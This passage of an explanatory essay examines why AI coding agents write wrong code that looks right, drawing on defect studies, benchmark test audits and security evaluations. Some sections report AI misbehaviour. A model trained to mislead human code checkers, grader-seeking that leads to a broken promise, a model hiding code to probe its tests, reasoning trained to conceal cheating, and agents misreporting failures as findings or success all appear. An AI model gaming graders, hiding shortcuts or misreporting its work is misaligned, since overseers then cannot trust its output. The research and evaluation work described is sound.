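The models in the main comparison are no longer current, so Improta and colleagues also tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, chosen from those most likely to produce defects or security warnings. Its code had defects on about two thirds of the tasks and security warnings on about one third. These results show that a newer model still has both problems, but because of how the tasks were chosen, they don't show how common the problems are in ordinary work.

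### Code that people checked before submitting it

In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) studied a setting much closer to ordinary work. Editing tools at Google record whether a person or an AI feature produced each piece of code. The researchers used these records to compare warnings in human and AI code across 10.46 million lines of C++ from April 2025 to April 2026. They counted warnings per thousand lines, which keeps differences in code length from distorting the comparison.

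A ratio above 1 in the table means that AI-written code had more warnings of that type per line.

| Type of warning | Ratio of AI to human rate | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated functions | 1.41 | Calling a function that the library's makers have replaced |
| Copying and memory use | 1.39 | Copying a long list when the program could hand over the original |
| Numbers and conversions | 1.25 | Storing a number in a type too small to hold it |
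| Links between files | 1.15 | Including a file that the code doesn't need |
| Dead or unused code | 0.97 | Keeping a line that never has any effect |
| Misused or invalid calls | 0.93 | Using a function in a way its makers didn't intend |
| Missing or invalid starting values | 0.86 | Reading a variable before giving it a value |
| Lifetime of data in memory | 0.71 | Using data after the program has discarded it |

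The AI-to-human ratio for correctness and safety warnings was 0.94, so AI-written code did slightly better than human code. It did worse mainly in efficiency, where the ratio was 1.23, and maintainability, where it was 1.08. Calls to outdated functions resemble calls to invented interfaces in that neither suits the current version of the library. But an outdated call still works, so nobody has to fix it immediately.

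These warnings come from code that developers had edited and colleagues had reviewed, so the model's first drafts may have been worse. Builds, which compile and link the code, failed about 1.3 times as often for AI-written changes. Sanitizers, which check a running program for problems such as memory errors, also reported about 1.3 times as many problems in AI-written code.

But those two ratios don't adjust for the size of the change. The typical AI-written change was 89 lines long and the typical human one 33, and a longer change has more room for mistakes. Per line, AI-written code may have done no worse on these checks either.

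The models' C++ also had about twice as many loops as human code and far fewer calls to the standard library, the ready-made functions that come with the language. In a person, this might be a sign of inexperience, because a beginner who doesn't know a function exists has to write a loop instead. But a model may well be able to use the function when prompted. Tran and colleagues say that the preference for loops vanishes when models get suitable guidance. Their own experiment gives weaker support, since specific feedback on 50 functions reduced the targeted efficiency warnings by only 11.1 per cent.

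### Students, juniors and the missing comparison

The most direct comparison between a model's bugs and real students' bugs is the *Synthetic Students* study by MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to insert bugs into code. Without further guidance, GPT-4 produced an implausible mix of errors, including many that real students would be unlikely to make. It came much closer when the researchers described common student errors and told it how often they occur.

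GPT-4 is now an old model, and it made these bugs on request. In the experiment, it was poor at imitating students' mistakes unless it had help. The mistakes a model makes while trying to write correct code could be more or less like students' mistakes than these bugs are. The result is directly useful to teachers who want realistic practice exercises, but it is little help in deciding how to review an agent's work.

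Evidence about junior professionals is even thinner. In the survey that Gao and colleagues describe, respondents said that misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases were hard to diagnose and were more like the mistakes developers make themselves. Karpathy similarly thinks an agent's typical mistake is a wrong assumption. But the survey had only 34 respondents, who were judging models much weaker than today's, and they compared the models' bugs with those of developers in general.

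The studies that counted defects have the same limitation, because their human code came from groups that mix beginners with experts: contributors to public projects, people solving contest problems and Google's engineers. At Google, people with different amounts of experience may also use AI to different extents, and Tran and colleagues list author experience among the factors that could distort their comparison.

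The case for treating a model like a junior therefore rests on indirect evidence. Agents and newcomers both struggle with systems they don't know, but none of the comparisons above shows that they make the same mistakes in the same proportions. To test this, researchers could give junior programmers and a current agent the same vague requests in the same unfamiliar project, then run both sets of changes and sort the faults by type. They would also need to hide who wrote each change, because reviewers might otherwise label the same fault a hasty assumption in a junior's code and a hallucination in the agent's.

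## Why does a model's wrong code look right?

A model's wrong code looks right for three main reasons. Models learn by imitating existing code, and a wrong line can resemble that code as closely as a correct one does. Further training rewards whatever passes the model's developers' checks, which miss some mistakes. And when a request leaves something out, a model often fills the gap with a common but unstated assumption.

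All three causes could have produced the zero in the sales function. Many existing programs catch an error and substitute a default value. A program that returned a number may also have scored better in training than one that crashed, and the request didn't specify what to do about a missing figure. Nobody could tell from the finished function which cause was responsible, so researchers have to study them through experiments.

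### Likely code and correct code

Pretraining does not run the code the model learns from or check it against what its author needed, so the model also learns mistakes common in that code.

Suppose a shop adds extras to larger orders. The file already contains two rules, and a programmer has written a comment for a third:

```python
def order_extras(total):
    extras = []
    if total >= 20:
        extras.append("free sample")
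    if total >= 100:
        extras.append("gift wrap")
    # free delivery on orders over 50
    if total
```

"Over 50" calls for `>`. But both of the rules above use `>=`, as does a lot of other code with thresholds. The comment and the existing code therefore pull the model's prediction in different directions. With invented figures, the probabilities might be:

| Next token | Probability | Result |
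|---|---|---|
| `>=` | 0.47 | Wrong for an order of exactly 50 |
| `>` | 0.45 | Correct |
| `=>` | 0.0001 | Python rejects the line |
| Anything else | 0.0799 | Varies |

The probability of a whole line is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If `50` comes next with probability 0.97 and the colon with 0.99, the wrong line has a probability of 0.47 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.45. The correct line has a probability of about 0.43. Software that picks tokens according to these probabilities will write the wrong line in about 45 of every 100 attempts. If it always picks the most likely token, it will write the wrong line every time.

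A current model would probably get such a simple rule right, but the same mistake can happen wherever common practice conflicts with a particular request.

The reversed sign `=>` was one of the beginners' mistakes in the Java study. A model is very unlikely to write it here because working Python code almost never compares numbers that way. Imitation generally makes a model avoid mistakes that are rare in existing code, including most of those that a compiler would reject. It gives much less protection against a mistaken `>=`, because `>=` is correct in many other programs.

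*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested early code models on 16,899 one-line bugs that developers of Java projects had later fixed. The researchers gave each model the code up to the faulty line, then compared its continuation with both the bug and the fix. The largest model, a version of OpenAI's early Codex (not the current agent of the same name), reproduced the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times. The other 10,180 continuations matched neither, and about 90 per cent of those the researchers checked by hand were wrong.

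Codex gave the bugs and the fixes it reproduced similar probabilities, so the model's own probabilities were little help in telling them apart.

Every test case was a place where a person had already made a mistake, so these lines were probably harder than average. Codex's ratio of two bugs for every correct line may therefore not hold in ordinary use. The models were also much weaker than today's and couldn't run their code. The study is most useful for showing directly that a model can assign a wrong line as much probability as the right one.

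Jesse and colleagues also found that Codex did much better with a comment added above the line, producing 5,149 fixes and 5,329 bugs. But another model had written these comments from the corrected code, so they may have revealed part of the answer. When the comments were written from the buggy code instead, Codex still produced only about 1.6 bugs per fix, compared with two when there was no comment. So in many cases Codex could write the correct line, but needed more context to make it more likely than the buggy one.

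Names, comments and layout are often easier to predict than logic. After `for review in`, the word `reviews` is a good guess in almost any program, and indentation follows fixed rules. But the right comparison or formula depends on what the program is for, which may be stated in another file or not at all. A model can therefore write tidy code that solves the problem incorrectly.

Wrong code is more likely to show signs of confusion when a person wrote it. A programmer who has lost track of a function may leave a variable called `total2`, an abandoned attempt in a comment, or a condition checked twice. A reviewer who sees these signs knows where to slow down. The larger comparison by Improta and colleagues found that models' functions resemble one another in style, so a reviewer gets fewer of these signs from them.

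This is only a rule of thumb, because people's mistakes can look ordinary too. Jesse and colleagues collected only bugs that people had written. The bugs that Codex reproduced had lasted for a median of 265 commits before somebody fixed them, compared with 106 for those where Codex wrote the fix. Tidiness is therefore weak evidence that code is correct, whoever wrote it. People and models probably differ most when they have misunderstood the whole task, since people who don't understand what they are doing rarely write smooth code.

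### Training against an imperfect judge

Models repeat people's mistakes because they learn to imitate people's code. Reinforcement learning can add a different kind of mistake. If the grader that scores a model's attempts can't distinguish a correct program from a convincing wrong one, training rewards both equally.

The most direct evidence about code comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. People are too slow to rate every answer, so developers usually use a program that imitates their judgement.

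Wen and colleagues first observed how people checked programs and found that their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. They therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, meaning those that most of the untrained model's programs could already pass. This reward approximated a hurried human's judgment fairly well. Its correlation with the evaluators' judgments was 0.59, only slightly below the 0.63 correlation among the evaluators themselves.

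The model was small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It wrote programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark of programming-contest tasks with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs for 250 problems. The programs came from the model before and after this training, and the students didn't know which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements.

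After the model was trained, the share of its programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct barely rose. The students' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. Their false success rate, the share of wrong programs they accepted, rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. Nine of the ten still made more errors on those programs, but with so few people the result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

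Wen and colleagues examined how wrong programs got past the students. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all of the student's three to five tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the student's first test, although it passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's.

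After training, the model's wrong programs were also harder to read, but they looked right because they passed quick checks. They had more complicated branches and loops, and fewer helper functions, the small named functions that divide a program into manageable parts. Students who couldn't follow the logic relied more on their tests, which the model had in effect been trained to pass. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

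To test whether the weak reward caused the problem, the researchers trained another version that was rewarded only for passing all the tests. This version wrote more correct programs, and the students' rate of false success rose much less. The problem therefore came mainly from what the reward missed, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The size of the effect may not carry over to current models. Wen and colleagues deliberately used a weak reward, and developers now often train coding models against many more tests. Their evaluators were students judging solutions to contest problems, rather than engineers reviewing changes to a project they knew. But some incorrect code can pass even stronger tests.

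### Newer evidence on pleasing the grader

Research on larger models suggests that long training can make them respond more to what they expect a grader to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

A model that aims to please its grader usually behaves like one that aims to help its users, because the grader mostly rewards helpful work. To tell the two aims apart, the researchers trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers checked whose preference each one followed.

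On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones, though the trend was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, the balance between the two changed comparatively little during training.

One of the three coding habits in the study was whether a program stops immediately at an error or catches it and returns a fallback value. A model's expectations about its grader may therefore affect whether it writes code like the sales function.

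Højmark and colleagues also tested a case where following the grader meant breaking a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9 per cent of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

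These experiments measured style and honesty, not how often the code was wrong, and o3 is no longer a current model. But Højmark and colleagues also cite the testing organisation METR's evaluation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. During one task, that model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests it would face.

One way to catch such behaviour is to read the model's reasoning, the working notes it writes before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which reading the reasoning became less useful. The training put pressure on the reasoning as well as on the solutions. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating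 in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

In a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Training can evidently remove mentions of shortcuts from a model's explanation without removing the shortcuts from its code, so a harmless-looking explanation doesn't prove that the model took none.

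*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) suggests that imperfect grading also leads models to write code that hides errors. Any judge can see a crash but may miss a wrong or incomplete result, so training may favour code that keeps running after something has gone wrong. Automatic tests could have the same effect, because a crash early in a program can make every later test fail, whereas a wrong fallback value fails only the tests that check it.

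Parris built a scanner that looks for code of this kind, such as a function that reports success after failing to save its data. It found 0.435 serious cases per file in 955 files attributed to AI, compared with 0.242 in 955 human-written files. The difference fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish the cause. Models could have learned the pattern from existing code, and some of the flagged functions may intentionally continue after an error. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to train similar models with different penalties for crashing and compare their code.

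### What the request leaves out

Even a perfectly trained model can't know a fact that appears nowhere in the request or the project, so it has to ask or guess. A guess based on common practice is often correct, which is one reason it looks reasonable when it's wrong.

*Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Molzam Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 865 programming tasks and examined the 114 that all six failed. In 45 of the recorded cases, at least one model had treated an unfamiliar task as a familiar one. For example, one task asked whether a string of square brackets contained a nested pair within a valid sequence. All six models treated it as a version of a standard exercise and used a sensible method for that exercise instead, checking whether every opening bracket has a matching closing one.

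Other failures came from gaps in the task. For instance, models had to choose column names for an output file, and the hidden tests expected different ones. It's hard to call this a programming mistake, because a person couldn't have known the expected names from the request either. But in a real project, another program might depend on those names, and somebody would have to notice the mismatch.

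Greater knowledge sometimes made the guesses worse. One task was to write code that went through every address in a network range. By convention, programs often skip the first and last addresses because networks reserve them for special purposes. Claude Sonnet 4 skipped them too and failed, while the generally weaker Llama 3.3 followed the instructions exactly and passed. An experienced network engineer might have made the same assumption as Claude. Newer models have since replaced the six models, but better models may know even more conventions that don't apply to the task.

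Training can also discourage models from asking questions. When a model is rewarded for passing tests and nobody is there to answer it during the task, a guess is more likely to be rewarded than stopping to ask. This may partly explain why, as Karpathy complains, models don't ask for clarification when they should, though none of the studies here tests that explanation directly.

Several 2026 benchmarks test whether models can ask clarifying questions. *ClarEval* (2026) makes clear programming problems ambiguous by removing the goal, leaving out a necessary condition, or using vague terms, then measures how well a coding agent recovers the missing information. But it instructs the agent to ask if anything is unclear, so its results don't show how often agents would ask in everyday work, where many users give no such instruction.

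*ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that most research of this kind covers single functions or small fixes to existing projects. It describes one study, *Ask or Assume*, that uses a version of SWE-bench Verified with important details missing. (SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that uses tests to grade a model's changes for real issues from open-source Python projects.) When an agent builds a whole project, a missing requirement can affect how the parts fit together, so a wrong guess may be much harder to undo.

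Asking more questions doesn't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied 700 software tasks with missing information, found that agents' results often stopped improving or got worse as they asked more. Users also couldn't answer some of the questions. An agent that asked about everything would waste people's time, so it has to recognise which of its assumptions could change the result. In the sales example, it would be worth asking "What should I do if a store sends no figure?", but the agent could safely choose the function's name itself.

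### How confidence compares with correctness

If a model can't get clarification, it could at least mark which parts of its answer are uncertain. Reviewers could then give those parts more attention. This works only if the model's stated confidence is related to how often it's right.

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the actual success rate. If a calibrated agent gives each of 100 changes an 80 per cent chance of being correct, about 80 of them should be. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) expresses this as Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*, where *c* is the stated confidence, *p* is any given value of it, and *Y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

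A reviewer needs confidence scores that separate correct changes from wrong ones, and calibration alone doesn't guarantee that. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that gives every change a confidence of 70 per cent. If about 70 per cent of the changes are correct, the agent is well calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer decide which changes to check. A second hypothetical agent gives correct changes 95 per cent and wrong ones 30 per cent, so a reviewer would know which to check first.

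Recent agents have overestimated their chances of success even on average. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), researchers asked agents to estimate the chance that a coding task would succeed. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35 per cent of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro on 22 per cent. All three gave estimates that were too high, both before starting and after finishing. Their estimates were still too high when the researchers had them look for reasons why the finished work might be wrong.

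In one example from the paper, the estimate was 72 per cent before any code existed and rose to 78 per cent while the agent was working. One reason for the first estimate was that "the fix follows existing patterns in the codebase". Following existing patterns is usually a good idea, but it also made `>=` likely in the delivery rule. A model that judges its work by how familiar it looks is likely to trust the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

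These models are about a year old, and newer ones may judge themselves better. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that the general evidence on calibration is mixed, and cites a finding that training on human feedback can make a model's stated confidence less reliable. That may be because people rate confident answers more highly, which would be the same cause as in Wen's experiment.

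Agents can also be overconfident because they get more feedback on some mistakes than on others. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent that wrote code to carry out tasks in business-management software, such as handling stock. A misspelt field name caused an error message that the agent could act on, but a breach of company policy usually didn't. The agent reported success almost every time, whether or not its solution was right. In one case, it invented a rule that damaged LED boards had to be stored in a fridge and wrote working code that followed the rule.

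Running a coding agent again doesn't necessarily expose its mistake. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents attempted each task five times, and sometimes an agent submitted the same wrong change every time. An agent can make the same wrong assumption in every run because its training and the gaps in the request stay the same. People often take the repeated answer as a sign that it is right, as they might if five colleagues had reached it separately.

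## How much wrong code passes its tests?

An agent that runs a project's tests before submitting its work can fix many of its own mistakes, but a lot of wrong code still passes. On SWE-bench Verified, about a fifth of the changes that passed the original tests fail stricter ones. Some of the stricter tests check for things nobody asked for, so the true share of wrong changes is uncertain. Project maintainers who reviewed passing changes would have rejected about half, partly for reasons unrelated to whether the code worked.

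### Plausible patches

Researchers encountered this problem before language models could write useful code. In the 2010s they built automated repair tools, which tried many small changes to a faulty program and kept any change, or patch, that made all the tests pass.

Suppose a shop's program wrongly refuses an order for the last item in stock, so one of its tests fails. The right repair is to change `<` to `<=` in the stock check, but deleting the check also makes the test pass. If no test orders more items than the shop has, a tool that judges repairs only by these tests can't distinguish the two.

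Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes all the available tests, and "correct" only if it fixes the bug. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2015 papers for this distinction, by Qi and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues. Those studies found that many patches overfitted, meaning they suited the particular tests rather than the program's purpose.

### What the tests leave behind

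Tests catch some kinds of fault better than others, so they change the mix of mistakes as well as the number. Suppose agents write 1,000 changes, of which 700 are correct, 200 have obvious faults and 100 have subtle ones. The tests accept every correct change and catch 95 per cent of the obvious faults, but only 20 per cent of the subtle ones.

| Type of change | Written | Rejected by the tests | Accepted |
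|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Obvious fault | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Subtle fault | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 210 | 790 |

The tests reduce wrong changes from 30 per cent of what the agents wrote to 11 per cent of what the team accepts (90 out of 790). But they also raise the share of wrong changes that are subtle from a third to 89 per cent.

The agents made twice as many obvious mistakes as subtle ones, but someone who sees only the accepted changes would conclude that most of their mistakes are subtle. This may partly explain Karpathy's impression that agents' mistakes had become subtler, since agents that run their own code remove the obvious ones first. Junior programmers who run the tests before asking for a review filter their mistakes in the same way.

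Agents also revise a change that fails and run the tests again, much as the old repair tools kept searching until something passed. Suppose the agents revise all 210 rejected changes until they pass, and 150 end up correct while 60 have a fault the tests miss. The team now has 850 correct changes instead of 700, but it also has 150 wrong ones instead of 90, so the share of accepted work that is wrong rises from 11 to 15 per cent.

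### Measuring with stronger tests

To count the wrong changes that pass their tests, researchers need a better check than those tests. SWE-bench Verified takes its tests from the pull requests that originally fixed each issue. Developers wrote those tests to check their own fixes, not to distinguish every right solution from every wrong one.

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests for the benchmark's 500 issues in two stages. In the first, the model wrote new tests for each issue, then added tests for any lines related to the official fix that the new ones hadn't run. In the second, it wrote subtly wrong versions of the official fix that still passed the existing tests, then wrote tests that those versions failed.

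The researchers ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 changes that had passed the original ones. The changes came from the top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78 per cent. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, moving it from first place to fifth.

The deliberately wrong versions improved the tests the most. GPT-5's first set of new tests exposed at least one wrong change on 190 issues. Covering the lines those tests had missed raised this only to 198, whereas adding the second stage, which used the deliberately wrong versions, raised it to 251. Running more of the code is not enough, because a test can run a faulty line without checking the value that the line gets wrong.

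One issue concerned Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Django had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which is a named piece of text that a program can read when it starts. In simplified form, the official fix and the agents' changes differed in one place:

```python
env["PGPASSWORD"] = str(passwd)  # official fix
env["PGPASSWORD"] = passwd       # 25 of the agents' changes
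```

Environment variables must be text. If someone has entered the password as the number 12345, the first line converts it to text and the second causes an error. The original test used only the password `secret`, which is already text, so 25 changes without the conversion passed.

Two of the researchers read 100 of the rejected changes. Of these, 47 had mistaken logic, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others. Only one had an off-by-one error, the beginner's mistake that Rigby and colleagues counted in students' C programs. But all 100 had already passed a set of tests, so the figures describe only the faults that tests miss, not all the faults that agents produce.

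The result also depends on how thorough the tests are. UTBoost, an earlier tool for strengthening the same benchmark, rejected only 105 of the 11,041 changes. A later tool may well find wrong changes that SWE-ABS accepts.

### Tests that ask for too much

The Django example also shows why some of these rejections are open to dispute. Yu and colleagues describe the issue as a request for a new way of passing the password, with no mention of passwords stored as numbers. A careful programmer might convert a numeric password to text anyway, but another might reasonably say that it should be text already.

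SWE-ABS derives its tests from the official fix, so a test may check for something the fix happened to do but nobody needed. Yu and colleagues found such tests by hand on 53 of the 500 issues and corrected them before calculating the 19.78 per cent figure. If those 53 issues are left out instead, the tests reject 1,683 changes, or about 15 per cent of the total.

More of the disputed tests seem to have survived this check. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had AI reviewers judge 90 of the benchmark's changes to Django, of which SWE-ABS classed 60 as wrong and 30 as correct. After the reviews, they rechecked these classifications against written rules and changed eight from wrong to correct, mostly because the failing test checked a detail such as a helper function's name or a message's wording. They changed three others from correct to wrong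 because they found an input that the official fix handles and the agent's change does not.

That left 55 wrong changes. A model used as a judge classified 32 of them as cases where the issue might not require what the failing test checks, leaving 23 that were clearly wrong by the terms of the issue. If the same proportion, 23 of every 60 rejected changes, held across the whole benchmark, about 8 per cent of the passing changes would be clearly wrong, rather than 20 per cent.

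This estimate is rough because Shen and colleagues chose one change per issue from a single project, and because the judge was a model rather than a person. The three faults that SWE-ABS missed also suggest that counting only its rejections leaves out some wrong changes.

A benchmark's original tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspect. Five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and OpenAI's researchers examined them separately with the help of agents. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, and the researchers judged 200 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

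Faults in the tasks can make scores too low or too high. Some tests require a particular implementation that the instructions never mention, and some instructions omit a requirement that the tests check. In both cases, an agent can fail even though its code does everything that could reasonably be expected. Other tests cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete version passes. The engineers judged this weak coverage to be the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the researchers in 4.1 per cent. OpenAI has now withdrawn its recommendation to replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro.

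Benchmarks with harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from the harder SWE-Bench Pro, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

### What maintainers would accept

A team can settle some of these disputes by asking the project's maintainers. In a March 2026 experiment, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python tools in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They decided whether they would merge it into the project and gave their main reason if they wouldn't.

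Reviewers disagree with one another, so the researchers also slipped in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged years ago. The maintainers would have merged only 68 per cent of these. The researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34 per cent would become a score of 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that had passed the tests.

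But much of the rejected code worked. The maintainers could reject a change because it didn't fix the issue, because it broke something else, or because the code was poor, for example too long-winded or at odds with the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons make a change wrong in the sense used here, so the share of plausible-but-wrong changes must be below half. Poor code quality also became a more common reason for rejection as models improved. Claude Opus 4 passed review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many changes that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on quality.

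The researchers warn against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a person can revise a change after reviewers comment on it. They think better instructions could resolve many of the complaints about quality and conventions. The maintainers also worked without the project's usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human changes.

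The human changes are a high standard for a comparison with junior programmers, because they were finished work that had already gone through review, perhaps after several rounds of comments. A junior's first draft would be a fairer match for an agent's single attempt, but the experiment didn't include any.

### Faults that need an attacker

Tests are especially weak against security faults, because most people who write tests choose the inputs that ordinary users would send. This invented function checks whether another computer is responding:

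```python
def check_host(name):
    if len(name) > 100:
        raise ValueError("name too long")
    os.system("ping -c 1 " + name)
```

The code works for the name `example.com`. But `os.system` passes the whole text to the operating system's command line, where a semicolon starts a new command on many systems. An attacker who enters `example.com; rm orders.db` also deletes the shop's orders. The length check looks like a precaution but doesn't prevent this.

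*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes one such repair. An agent was asked to fix code that built a command from outside input. It added a length check and renamed some variables, but kept the call that ran the command. The repair passed the tests, which used only harmless inputs.

Bai and colleagues gave 150 security tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are programs that organise how one or more models work on a task. They scanned the code that passed its ordinary checks for signs of a vulnerability and reviewed each suspicious case by hand. In 1,030 valid runs they confirmed 170 of what they call silent failures, or about one run in six. (In the terms used here these are faults, since nothing goes wrong until somebody exploits them.)

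In 48.2 per cent of the confirmed cases, the agent left out a protection that the code needed. In 30.6 per cent it introduced a new vulnerability, and in 21.2 per cent it added a protection that was too weak, as with the length check.

The objection that the checks ask for too much is weaker here, because the tasks were about security and many of the instructions named the vulnerability that the agent had to repair. The one-in-six figure is a poor guide to current agents, though, because every framework ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. It also doesn't apply to everyday programming, where far fewer tasks involve code that an attacker can reach.

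### Newer models

Agents have improved much since these experiments. The best one in the SWE-ABS study passed the original tests on 78.8 per cent of issues, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 95 per cent by June 2026 (Digital Applied, 2026). The higher score comes from the same kind of test, so we can't tell from it how many of the passing changes are right.

The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by giving models some of its staff's work and grading the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The tasks included graphic design and research planning as well as programming, and the models did better on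 clearly defined work such as coding, so the 35 per cent of standards they failed to meet is not an estimate of how much of their code is wrong.

One of the failures closely resembles the zero in the sales function. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. In both cases the program finished and produced a believable number, so a test that checked only whether it ran would have passed.

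Epoch has since dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on the remaining tasks for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

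## Why do these faults surface late and resist debugging?

A fault like the one in GPT-6 Astra's experiment can stay hidden as long as the program produces believable output. By the time somebody doubts the output, the faulty line may be several steps away, and the model that wrote it no longer has a record of why it did so. Agents fix many of their errors early, so the long delays affect the rest.

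### From fault to failure

It can take a long time before all four conditions for noticing a failure hold at once. Take the sales function that enters 0 for a store whose feed times out, with some invented frequencies:

| What has to happen | How often |
|---|---|
| A feed times out, so the faulty line runs | 1 night in 30 |
| The store had sales that day, so the zero is wrong | 9 times in 10 |
| The zero changes the reported average | Always |
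| Somebody compares that night's average with the stores' own figures | 1 time in 20 |

Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.0015 per night, so the team would discover the fault after about 667 nights on average, or 22 months. The beginner's version needs only a timeout. It crashes after 30 nights on average. (The calculation assumes that people check on random nights, not because a figure looks odd.)

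If no test includes a dead feed, the line that enters the zero runs for the first time in production.

When code swallows an exception, it catches an error and continues as if nothing had happened, so no crash reveals the problem early.

The default value then determines how far the mistake spreads through the program. If the function had stored `None`, which Python uses for "no value", the program would have crashed a moment later when it tried to add `None` to the other figures. Zero is a valid number of sales, so Python adds it without raising an error.

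### Do models write code that fails quietly?

Parris proposes judging programs by their "failure truthfulness", meaning whether their output shows that something has gone wrong inside. Parris's AIRA scanner checks for 13 patterns that hide failures and leaves two more to human reviewers. It found more error-hiding code in AI files than in human ones.

In Parris's main comparison, the excess was largest in Python, where AI files had 2.3 times as many serious findings as human files of similar size. The ratio was 1.9 in JavaScript and 1.4 in TypeScript. The difference was also much clearer for some kinds of problem than for others:

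| Problem | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowed or badly handled exceptions | 263 | 185 |
| Safety checks relaxed outside production | 23 | 13 |
| Background tasks that nothing supervises | 80 | 96 |
| Degraded results presented as certain | 43 | 45 |
| Fallbacks scattered through the code | 33 | 35 |
| Return values that blur "nothing found" and "failed" | 30 | 32 |

Most of the excess is in exception handling. Fallbacks and ambiguous return values can hide failures just as well, and the scanner found them about equally often in both groups.

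Human code also fails silently. Cotroneo and colleagues found poorly handled exceptions more often in functions written by humans than in those written by models. This result and Parris's could both be right. The models in Cotroneo's study wrote single functions from short descriptions and may often have left out error handling, and a function that doesn't catch exceptions can't suppress them. Parris scanned files from agents' pull requests, where error handling is probably a larger part of the work.

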